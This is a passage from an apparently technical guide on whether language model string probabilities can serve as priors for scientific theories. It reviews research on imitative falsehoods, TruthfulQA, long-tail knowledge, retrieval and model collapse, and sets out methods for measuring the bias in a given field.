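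A text is evidence for a claim only if its writer would have been less likely to write it if the claim were false. A company that sells antacids profits from blaming acid for stomach problems whether or not acid causes them, so its advertisements are no evidence that it does, however many the company publishes.

### Training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Prediction training might favour true claims for a different reason. Correct answers often follow from one rule, whereas mistakes vary, and one rule may be easier for a model to learn than many unrelated errors. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models trained on contradictory answers prefer the correct ones. It is a single-author preprint, and its current version withdraws several claims made in the first.

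The main experiment used 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition the errors were random. In the other, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Krestnikov then measured how much probability a model gave the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

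share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + P(error 2) + …)

A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. The table gives the results by model size, in millions of parameters. The last column includes only problems whose right and wrong solutions were equally long, to remove the effect of length.

| Model size | Random errors, all possible errors counted | Random errors, only the one in the training text counted | Consistent false rule |
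|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5M | 18.6% | 65.5% | 46.7% |
| 12M | 31.6% | 76.0% | 48.3% |
| 26M | 44.1% | 80.3% | 48.1% |
| 86M | 59.0% | 77.6% | 49.3% |

The largest of these models gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the alternative contained random errors, which is odds of 1.4 to 1, or half a bit. It split the probability about evenly when the alternative followed a consistent false rule. A second set of problems gave almost the same results at this size, with 59.4% for the correct solution against random errors and about half against a consistent false rule.

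Small models spread probability over strings that never occur in training, so the low scores in the first column don't mean that these models are biased toward errors. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no errors, the smallest still assigned the correct solution only 64.1% of the probability among 18 candidates, while the 86M model assigned it 99.7%.

### Why pairwise tests exaggerated the preference

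The usual test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which favours the correct solution because the errors split their probability, as described earlier. A model with no preference gives 50% to the correct solution and 50% to all the errors together. With 12 possible errors, the average in the main experiment, each gets about 4%, so the correct solution is 12 times as probable as any one of them.

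The 86M model's share was 9 points above 50% counting all the errors, and 27.6 points above, about three times as much, counting only the error in the training text. The model also scored the correct solution higher than that error in 87.4% of pairs, which is 37.4 points above chance, or about four times the 9-point margin.

Splitting also explains the main evidence in the first version of the preprint. The smallest model preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairs with one false rule and in 79% with two false rules assigned at random. This looked like a preference for the simpler system, but the correct solution's share of the total probability was nearly the same in both cases, at 47.9% and 47.8%. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that models penalise a false system more heavily the more complicated it is, that consistent errors score below chance, and that the preference for correct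 answers appears at every model size.

### What the mathematics experiments imply for science

Models favored consistent errors even when these had only a modest majority in the training text. When 60% of the solutions followed a false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred the false one in 90%. Each problem in this test had only one false solution, so the figures weren't affected by probability being split among several. Random errors had a weaker effect. When there were four randomly wrong solutions for each correct one, the 86M model gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, compared with its 20% share of the solutions.

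Errors can vary from problem to problem and still escape correction. In another experiment, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, one digit in each problem determined which of ten wrong amounts the false answer would contain. The correct answer's share was 43–45%, compared with 54–57% when the errors were unpredictable. The correct answer was still more probable than the error the digit selected. Krestnikov can't tell whether the models moved towards the false system or just became less sure of the correct answer.

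The acid theory was closer to the consistent false rule than to the random errors, because it made connected claims about acid, antacids and diet that many textbooks repeated in similar words. The experiments suggest that a model would assign a low probability to a misprinted dose in one article more readily than to a mistaken theory repeated throughout the literature. A test on English Wikipedia paragraphs gave a similar result. Krestnikov trained models on a mixture of original paragraphs and copies in which, for example, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Across the four model sizes, the models gave the original the higher probability in only 46–49% of pairs.

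However, the 86M model gave the correct solution more probability (55.6%) than one consistent error, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it isn't clear which consistent errors a model will discount.

The results may also not carry over from mathematics to medicine. A model can compute the answer to an equation from the question alone, which it can't do for the cause of ulcers. But medical text contains indirect evidence, such as reports of patients who recovered on antibiotics, which could make the bacterial theory easier to predict. The mathematics solutions also didn't indicate who had written them. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger. The experiments are best read as a reason not to assume that prediction training will remove a consistent error on its own.

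### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because such answers are probable in its training text. GPT-3's answer that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis is probably an imitative falsehood, and a model that learned the training text better could be more likely to give it. Better learning might instead prevent ordinary errors, such as GPT-3's answer that 1241 × 123 is 14812.

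The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tested some of the questions on the largest GPT-3 model and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without that filter.

Human judges marked the models' answers, counting "I have no comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 20% with the standard prompt. One person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, scored 94%.

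Larger models were generally less truthful. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model gave truthful answers 17 percentage points less often than one a sixtieth of its size. When the prompt asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model generated only "You smash a mirror", while the largest generated the answer that you will have seven years of bad luck.

That example suggests that the trend arose partly because small models often avoided falsehood by saying little. The smallest GPT-3 model gave answers that were both true and informative 14% of the time, and the largest did so 18% of the time. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which doesn't allow evasive answers, and no model did significantly better than guessing on it. This version is more relevant to a builder who scores text, because it computed the string probability of each reference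 answer separately.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether the form of the questions was lowering the larger models' scores. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions left the scores about the same. The larger models also did worse than the smaller ones on the questions that hadn't been filtered against GPT-3. These checks support the explanation that the models were imitating popular errors, though Lin and colleagues say that weaknesses related to the questions' meaning are harder to rule out.

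### Later models and problems with the test

The trend reversed within about a year for the largest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Without that training, larger versions still did worse than smaller ones. DeepMind's model, Gopher, had learned from text filtered more heavily for high-quality scientific sources, so changing the training text may also help.

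*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that by 2025 larger base models no longer did worse than smaller ones, though the trend is less clear when models write their own answers. It also reports that base models still score well below tuned models of similar general ability, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that most of GPT-4's improvement on the benchmark came after tuning. A builder who judges a base model by a tuned model's score will therefore probably underestimate how much the base model favours popular errors.

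The multiple-choice version also has shortcuts. Many people now show a model all the answers at once and ask it to choose, instead of scoring each answer separately. Several wrong answers may be paraphrases of one another, so the model can do well by picking the odd one out. TurnTrout (*Gaming TruthfulQA*, 2025) calculated that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without using the question. Scoring each answer separately avoids this shortcut because the model never sees the other answers.

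Evans and colleagues responded with a version with one true and one false answer, similar in length and format where possible. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, and Evans and colleagues took this as a sign that models hadn't been using the extra options as clues. This is weak evidence, because guessing is right 50% of the time with two options and at most 20% of the time with five or six.

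Surface differences between true and false answers can also mislead a test that uses string probabilities. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of TruthfulQA, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A model that happened to give high probabilities to sentences beginning with "No" would look more truthful than it is.

### Asking tuned models about myths

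Tuned models now reject many popular misconceptions when asked about them directly. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 statements, such as "Stress is the primary cause of ulcers", were true or false. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22%, and GPT-4o accepted 24%. The figures for people were 51% and 63%.

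All 50 statements count as false, so a model that tends to answer "False" would score well without knowing any psychology. A fairer test would mix in true statements of the same kind. Koopman and Zuccon also can't tell whether the models saw more refutations than endorsements in training or learned to reject myths in some other way, since most developers don't disclose their training data.

The answers also depended on the prompt. In one test, each model wrote a passage defending a myth and then read that passage before judging the myth. Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51% and GPT-4o 41%, but Llama 4 accepted only 4%. When the passage explained why the claim was a myth, three of the four models accepted none. An elicited belief can therefore be accurate with a neutral prompt and still change sharply when the prompt includes a passage that takes a side.

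These results are elicited beliefs, so they don't show whether the same models would give popular errors high string probabilities.

### Whether models can track who is reliable

A model may treat some texts as better sources than others. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models group writers into personas, clusters of writers with similar beliefs and styles. A formal style and agreement with known facts might mark one cluster as truthful. The model would then continue a text as the kind of writer it infers from the context. If this is right, a prompt that resembles a careful medical review should give a better prior than one that resembles a forum post.

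The first piece of evidence came from the internal states of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. Using those states from before Alpaca began its answer, a simple classifier could predict whether the answer would be truthful with up to about 70% accuracy. But always predicting "untruthful" would have been right about 61% of the time, because only 39% of Alpaca's answers to the test questions were truthful.

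The researchers then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to some of TruthfulQA's questions and tested it on other questions about unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 74% of its new answers truthful, up from 39%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. The improvement on a separate set of 83 misconceptions, from 54% to 59%, was within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may have partly learned to say "no" more often.

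An experiment with invented arithmetic gives clearer evidence of how personas could work. Each equation in the training text began with its writer's name, and each operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version, some writers were usually right about every operator and others were usually wrong. When the model was given a reliable writer's name and an operator it had never seen that writer use, it tended to give the true answer. In the other version, each writer was right about different operators, and the model no longer did this. It even gave false answers for the most reliable writer, because the most similar writer in the training text was wrong about the operator being tested.

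The persona account explains how a model could learn to trust a medical textbook over an advertisement for a miracle cure, but not how it could avoid errors that good sources share, such as the acid theory in its day. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept. Krestnikov's results don't contradict the persona account, because those solutions had no named writers or differences in style for a model to use.

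Repetition can also override a model's preference for credible sources. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting claims attributed to different kinds of invented sources. The models preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Schuster's remedy reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. The experiment tested repetition in the prompt, not in training, but it is relevant to systems that give a model articles before asking for a probability, because ten reports of one press release could outweigh a better source.

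### Measuring the gap in one's own field

General tests can't tell a builder how much popularity distorts the prior in, say, gastroenterology or soil science. A small test made from that field's own errors can:

1. Collect settled questions on which a popular claim turned out to be wrong, and pair each error with its accurate rival. Fifty pairs would be a reasonable start. Both claims need to appear in the literature, since claims that people rarely write about at all require a separate check.
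2. Collect a second set of pairs in which the popular claim is the accurate one. Without these, a model that simply favoured unusual claims would look well informed.
3. Write both claims in each pair at the same length and in the same style, without negations. "A bacterium causes most stomach ulcers" can compete with "Stress causes most stomach ulcers", but "Stress does not cause ulcers" would introduce the problem found in TruthfulQA. Include several wordings of each claim and all the common forms of the error.
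4. Get the probabilities with exactly the model, prompt and method that will produce the prior.

The gap for each pair, in bits, is:

gap = log₂ P(accurate claim) − log₂ P(popular error or other rival)

If truth and popularity have separate effects that add up, they work together in the second set of pairs and against each other in the first. Averaging the gaps over each set therefore lets the builder separate them:

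effect of truth = (average gap when the truth is popular + average gap when the error is popular) / 2

effect of popularity = (average gap when the truth is popular − average gap when the error is popular) / 2

Suppose the averages are +7 bits when the truth is popular and −3 bits when the error is popular. Truth then contributes 2 bits and popularity 5. This assumes that the popular claims are about equally dominant in both sets, which researchers can check by counting the articles that mention each claim.

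With these numbers, a popular theory leads its rival by 7 bits on average if it is true and by 3 bits if it is false. A lead of 5 bits for a new theory is therefore no evidence either way. A lead of 7 bits is weak evidence if the gaps vary a lot between pairs. For example, if the gaps are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 4 bits, a 7-bit lead should multiply the odds by only 1.6, or 0.7 bits. Taking the lead at face value would multiply them by 128.

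Testing a model on settled questions is likely to overstate how well it distinguishes true claims from often-repeated ones, because much of the text on those questions was written after someone had corrected the error. On an open question, nobody may have corrected the error yet. Errors corrected shortly before the model's training data end make a harder and more relevant test, since most of the text still repeats them.

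## Checking how the prior treats little-documented subjects

A theory that only a few specialised papers discuss can get a low prior even if nobody has published a false claim about its subject. A language model usually learns a specific fact only after that fact has appeared many times in its training data. Until then, the model predicts whatever answer is typical for that kind of question.

### Why a model falls back on the typical case

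Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies that gave each person's birthplace, university, employer and three other details. Very early in training, the models learned how common each answer was across the whole population. Their performance then plateaued at the level achievable from those frequencies alone. They learned which details belonged to whom only after the plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, so the models relied on typical answers for longer when each person came up less often.

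Learning the overall frequencies of details such as birthplaces helps a model predict every biography, while learning one person's birthplace helps only with biographies of that person. Zucchet and colleagues add that a model may need to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the details go with the name. By the same logic, a model that has seen little text about a rare disease will tend to predict the usual cause of diseases of that kind.

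### Not knowing and being confidently wrong

Falling back on the typical case does the most harm when the model is confident. Suppose a rare disease has four candidate explanations, and two experiments each favour the right one over every rival by a factor of ten. If the model initially gave the right explanation a probability of 25%, the experiments raise it to 97%, but if the model gave it 0.1%, they raise it to only 9%.

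The biography experiments produced confident errors too. As soon as the models began to learn about individuals, they started making overconfident predictions about people who weren't in the training text, though with less confidence than for people who were.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model fails by answering falsely or by not answering. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 and Llama 2-70B both became less accurate as subjects became more obscure. But Llama 2-70B gave more false answers, while GPT-4 gave fewer because it more often gave no answer.

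A model can also be confident in an answer because the answer is well known. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that models' confidence in their multiple-choice answers stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 regardless of how popular the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. The popular options were right so rarely that most of them must have been decoys, so someone building a prior should expect a smaller fall in accuracy elsewhere. When the right answer was "none of the above", the models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

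### Counting the documents behind each answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on a question with the number of training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence, using a program called an entity linker to find the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text. When they read 300 of the matching documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. Counts based on the subject alone or the answer alone predicted accuracy less well. Among subject and answer pairs that appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither of those counts was correlated with accuracy.

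BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with about 10,000. Question difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, since on a second set of questions, people who could read the background text did best on those with the fewest relevant documents.

To test whether the documents caused the accuracy, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They then took 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions with few, so there was little accuracy to lose. The deletions removed about 30% of the collection, and the second model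 trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Training a third model without a random 30% of the documents would have measured that effect. But a slight overall decline is unlikely to explain such a large drop, so the experiment is good evidence that the documents caused the accuracy.

Accuracy on rare questions improved with model size, but slowly. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and estimated that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people, more than five million times as many as it had.

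Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by monthly views of its Wikipedia page. They wrote 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a given film. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and a version of GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects. When a type of question had few possible answers, models often gave the most common one, such as "red" for a colour, as also happened in the biography experiments.

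### Whether newer models have closed the gap

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a single-author company preprint, tested 201 models on about 1,300 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. The best models scored only 22–28% on the most obscure tier, partly by luck. Among 100 open models released between 2023 and 2026, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size.

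Scores on the top tier are low partly because Li sorted questions into tiers by which reference models could answer them. The scores also count a refusal as a wrong answer, although a refusal is less harmful than a confident error for someone building a prior. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% to 61.9% between versions 4.6 and 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes storing a fact from recalling it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as stored if a model can supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model can also answer four separate questions about it. The table gives Gemini 3 Pro's results, with recall as a share of the stored facts.

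| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

Reasoning therefore closes much of the gap, but mostly for facts the model has already stored. In models built to reason, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, and at most 20% of facts they hadn't stored. That fits Li's finding that reasoning gave no benefit on the most obscure tier. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also found that reasoning lets models recall more of what they have stored, and that weaker models gain the most. The Wikipedia results may be too favourable for specialised science, since even a rarely viewed Wikipedia page covers a fairly prominent subject.

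*Beyond Questions* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout and found that how much a subject's popularity mattered also depended on the model.

Most of these tests concern isolated facts, such as names and dates, which a model can't work out from anything else. A model has more to reason from when it judges a theory. *CommonWhy* (2026) asked models to explain why something was so, and every model did worse on obscure subjects, though for the best one, OpenAI's o3, the difference was small (67.9% against 68.5%). In Huang, Long and colleagues' *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026), a test of 27 models on human genes, models were substantially less accurate on genes with few published papers. But the little-studied genes had placeholder names beginning with "LOC", while many well-studied genes have names that hint at what they do, so the amount of literature can't explain the whole gap.

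### A textbook theory against ten papers

Suppose a model's training text has 10,000 documents linking ulcers to acid and ten specialised papers linking them to a bacterium (invented numbers again). A specialist who had read the ten papers might put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of acid. The table compares that prior with two that a model might give, using experiments that each favour the bacterium by a factor of ten.

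| Source of the prior | Odds, acid to bacterium | Bacterium after one experiment | Bacterium after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 4 to 1 | 71% | 99.6% |
| Model that favours neither theory | 1 to 1 | 91% | 99.9% |
| Model that falls back on the typical case | 1000 to 1 | 1% | 50% |

The model that favours neither theory is 2 bits away from the specialist, and the one that falls back on the typical case is 8 bits away. Odds of 1000 to 1 would be defensible if the ten papers didn't exist and acid caused nearly all similar diseases. Those odds are too high here because the papers contain evidence that the prior leaves out.

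A model could give odds of 1000 to 1 against the bacterial theory without having learned anything from the papers. It could also give those odds after learning their contents, because string probability can reflect the ratio of 10,000 documents to ten. A builder can distinguish these cases by giving the model the opening of each paper and checking whether it can supply a detail that is hard to guess, such as the number of patients. If it can't do this for any of the papers, it probably never stored them, and including them in the prompt may help. If it can, and can also describe the evidence when asked, the low prior probably comes from how rarely people write about the theory, and an elicited belief is likely to be a better starting point than string probability.

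The model may also leave the theory off its list of candidates. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble producing an answer when a question reversed the order of the original text, but no more trouble recognising it among several options. For example, a paper may introduce a bacterium and then the disease it causes, while someone building a prior starts with the disease and asks for causes. A model might therefore fail to propose the bacterium but assess it sensibly once someone names it. Adding candidates from a literature search or a specialist guards against this.

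### Plotting error against document counts

To measure how documentation affects the prior in a particular field, a builder can collect settled questions whose accurate answers range from rarely to widely documented. Each question needs the same number of mutually exclusive candidate theories. The builder then counts the documents in an open corpus that mention both the cause and the effect in the accurate answer, reads a sample to see how many are relevant, and groups the questions by document count into tenfold ranges, such as 1–10 and 10–100.

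The measure of error should penalise confident mistakes more than ignorance:

penalty = −log₂(prior given to the accurate theory)

With four candidate theories, a model that gives each the same probability has a penalty of 2 bits. If the average penalty rises towards 2 bits as documents become scarcer, the model mostly lacks information about the rarer subjects. If it rises well above 2 bits, the model is giving high probability to wrong theories on some rare subjects, and giving every theory the same prior would lower the penalty.

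A plot of accuracy could hide this problem. Suppose each rare question has four candidate theories, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 70% on half of the questions and 0.1% on the other half. The model picks the correct theory half the time, twice as often as guessing, but its average penalty is 5.2 bits, compared with 2 bits for an even prior. The even prior is much safer for a system that will go on to collect data.

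The documents can be counted in a different corpus from the one that trained the model. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for the same trivia questions across five text collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. The agreement may be weaker for specialised papers, especially paywalled ones, so a count from a database of journal articles is a useful second check.

Two other factors can look like an effect of rarity. First, if a rare theory's rivals are always popular, the plot combines the effects of its rarity and their popularity, so the set should include questions on which every candidate is rare. Second, the rare questions may be harder. One can test for this by giving the model a passage that answers each question. If the penalty stays high even with the passage, it probably has a cause other than rarity.

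### Supplying the literature in the prompt

Retrieval (searching a collection of documents and adding the results to the prompt) works well when it finds the right passage. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph known to contain the answer, the models no longer did worse on questions about rare subjects. Paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search also improved accuracy on both common and rare questions, with the largest gains on rare ones, though the search worked slightly less well for rare subjects.

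Search can also introduce errors. In the tests by Mallen and colleagues, it corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of questions but turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. The top search result contained the right answer for 88% of the questions in the first group and 14% of those in the second. Searching only when the subject was unpopular gave the best overall accuracy, 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike.

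*Think Before You Link* (2026) tested whether models could match names to the right Wikipedia entries. Reasoning without search had no significant effect on rare entries. Search raised one reasoning model's score by 3.8% overall and by 18.8% on entries with sparse records. Finding the right document was still the main difficulty, since failed searches caused 72% of the remaining errors.

Giving a model a relevant document doesn't guarantee a better answer. Huang and colleagues gave models the abstracts of papers about a gene and asked them to list its functions in biologists' standard vocabulary. The abstracts brought no consistent improvement, and the models listed fewer correct terms and more unsupported ones. The researchers suggest that the models struggled to translate the abstracts' prose into that vocabulary. Few papers state how probable their theory is, so a model would also have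 to infer a probability from the text.

The builder should search for literature on every candidate theory and supply similar amounts for each. Searching only for the rare theory would give it an advantage. Adding the top results for "causes of stomach ulcers" could fill the prompt with pages about acid, and in Schuster's experiments, repetition in a prompt could outweigh the credibility of a source. It is also better to ask the model how likely a theory is than to score the probability of the theory's text, because any passage that names a theory tends to make its wording more probable, even if the passage argues against it.

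## Checking for rare ideas lost through training on model-written text

A theory can become rarer in training text without anyone arguing against it, because language models now write part of the text that later models are trained on. An idea that seldom appears in one model's output may be rarer still in the next model's training data. Researchers call this loss of rare content "model collapse."

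### How chance removes an idea

In the simplest version, each model learns the exact frequencies in a sample of texts, then writes the sample from which the next model learns. Suppose that 900 texts in 1,000 blame acid for ulcers, 99 blame stress and one blames a bacterium. The next sample of 1,000 texts contains one bacterium text on average, but the chance that it contains none is

(1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.37

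If the sample contains no texts about the theory, the next model gives the theory a probability of zero, so no later sample can contain it. If the sample contains one, the theory faces the same 37% risk of disappearing in the next sample.

| Generations | Chance of loss, starting at 1 text in 1,000 | Chance of loss, starting at 10 texts in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 3 | 63% | 1% |
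| 10 | 84% | 18% |

The risk of losing a theory depends on the number of texts about it. A theory with ten papers in a collection of a billion documents is about as likely to be lost as one with ten in 1,000, if each new sample of documents is as large as the last.

Chance can also make an idea more common. In the 16% of cases where the bacterial theory survives ten generations, it becomes about six times as frequent on average, so its mean frequency over all cases is still 1 in 1,000. But a developer has only one model, and the theory is probably missing from it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise argues that averages over many training sequences give little guidance, because developers normally run only one.

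Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that this process ends with a single idea, and that each idea's chance of being the one that remains equals its original frequency. Acid therefore has a 90% chance of remaining and the bacterium a 0.1% chance, whichever theory is true. Real models, however, generalise, so they may give an unseen idea a small probability instead of zero, and may also give some probability to nonsense.

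### The language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. Training it further on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on other Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. They then gave it each 64-token block of the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens. They trained the next generation on this model-written text and repeated the process for nine generations.

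Shumailov and colleagues report that performance worsened by "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when later generations trained on none of the original articles. They apparently mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points from 34. The loss was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Someone building a prior from theories generated by such a model might get fewer serious candidates and more nonsense.

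The method probably exaggerates the loss of rare content, because the models wrote their text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This systematically left out rare continuations, in addition to those lost by chance.

### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that new data replace old data. They trained sequences of small language models on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error on held-out stories rose with every generation. When the output was added to the existing data, the error stayed level or fell. Dataset size didn't explain the difference, because the error still rose, though more slowly, when the replacement datasets grew at the same rate as the combined ones.

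The mathematical analysis uses linear models, which fit straight-line relationships. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error. With accumulation, the text from generation i makes up 1/i of the data and adds error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. The table gives the total error in units of the first generation's error.

| Generations | New data replace old | Growing dataset, all model-written | Original data kept (upper bound) |
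|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Keeping the original data also protects a rare theory in the ulcer example. After ten batches of 1,000 model-written texts, the collection has 11,000 texts and still includes the original one about the bacterium. The theory's frequency can fall by at most a factor of 11, or 3.5 bits, which one experiment favoring the theory ten to one would roughly offset. The chance of that worst case is about 5%, compared with an 84% chance of losing the theory entirely when new texts replace old ones.

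However, a limit on average error doesn't guarantee that rare features survive. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on models that generate faces. With accumulated data, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories seemed to disappear. The language experiment couldn't have revealed much loss of this kind, because its "original" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a kindergarten reading level and would have contained few rare ideas.

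### Which conditions resemble current training

Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require average error to rise, to rise sharply or to grow without limit. Others concern the loss of variety, the disappearance of rare content or the appearance of invented content. By their reading, perplexity in the OPT-125m experiment rose, then settled 12.5–50% above the first model's. The experiment shows collapse if the term covers output like the jackrabbit text, but not if it requires error to grow without limit.

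For building a prior, the relevant definition of model collapse is the loss of rare content, because a model can lose a theory that appears in ten papers and still predict medical text very well on average.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that developers keep their old data, collect more and filter it more carefully, while the human-written share falls. These conditions are much closer to accumulation than to replacement. They conclude that average performance should hold up but that models will lose some rare content, at an unknown rate. They also note that research on accumulation had dealt only with average error. Two of the four authors also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

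By the paper's estimate, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Rare ideas can disappear much sooner. With the ulcer frequencies above and samples of 1,000 texts, the standard theory of random drift predicts that it takes about 650 generations on average until only one ulcer theory remains, but the bacterial theory has probably disappeared by the second generation.

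The source of the model-written text matters too. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing if the other model learned only from stable sources. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then pooled and redistributed their output for ten rounds. A single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly, and four models had the lowest average perplexity over the ten rounds. The test again measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, so it is only indirect evidence about which ideas survive.

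### How much text models now write

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of web pages contained model-written or model-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year. They analysed 5.1 million pages and corrected for the detectors' errors. The share ranged from 27.5% on the least central sites to 11.6% on the most central, which are those that other important sites link to. New sites have a higher share, about 35% for those published by mid-2025, according to an estimate reported in The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

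Scientific papers have changed faster. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, looked for words that became unusually common after ChatGPT's release. For example, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, when the earlier trend predicted 33%. The trend implies that 67 of every 100 abstracts would have lacked the word without models, and that at least 17 of those 67 gained it through a model, which puts model use at 25% or more. With a larger set of words, the estimate for full papers reached 89%. The main weakness of this method is that people may have started using the models' vocabulary in their own writing.

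An earlier paper from the same group, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025), estimated that at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024 were written with LLM assistance. The new method gives 31% for the same year, so much of the apparent jump comes from better measurement. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) puts the share in astronomy at 54% for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026.

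These figures don't measure how often the ideas came from a model. Nearly all the astronomers who declared using a model said they used it to edit language, and a researcher can defend an unpopular theory in prose that a model has polished. But Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of model use in 68% of passages from Discussion sections, compared with 32% of equally long passages from Methods. Authors usually compare rival explanations in the Discussion, so a model's biases could distort a prior most there.

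### How much weight a minority theory can lose

Let s be the share of training text in which a model chose the content, and let r be how often such text mentions a minority theory, relative to human text. The theory's lost weight is then

bits lost = −log₂(1 − s(1 − r))

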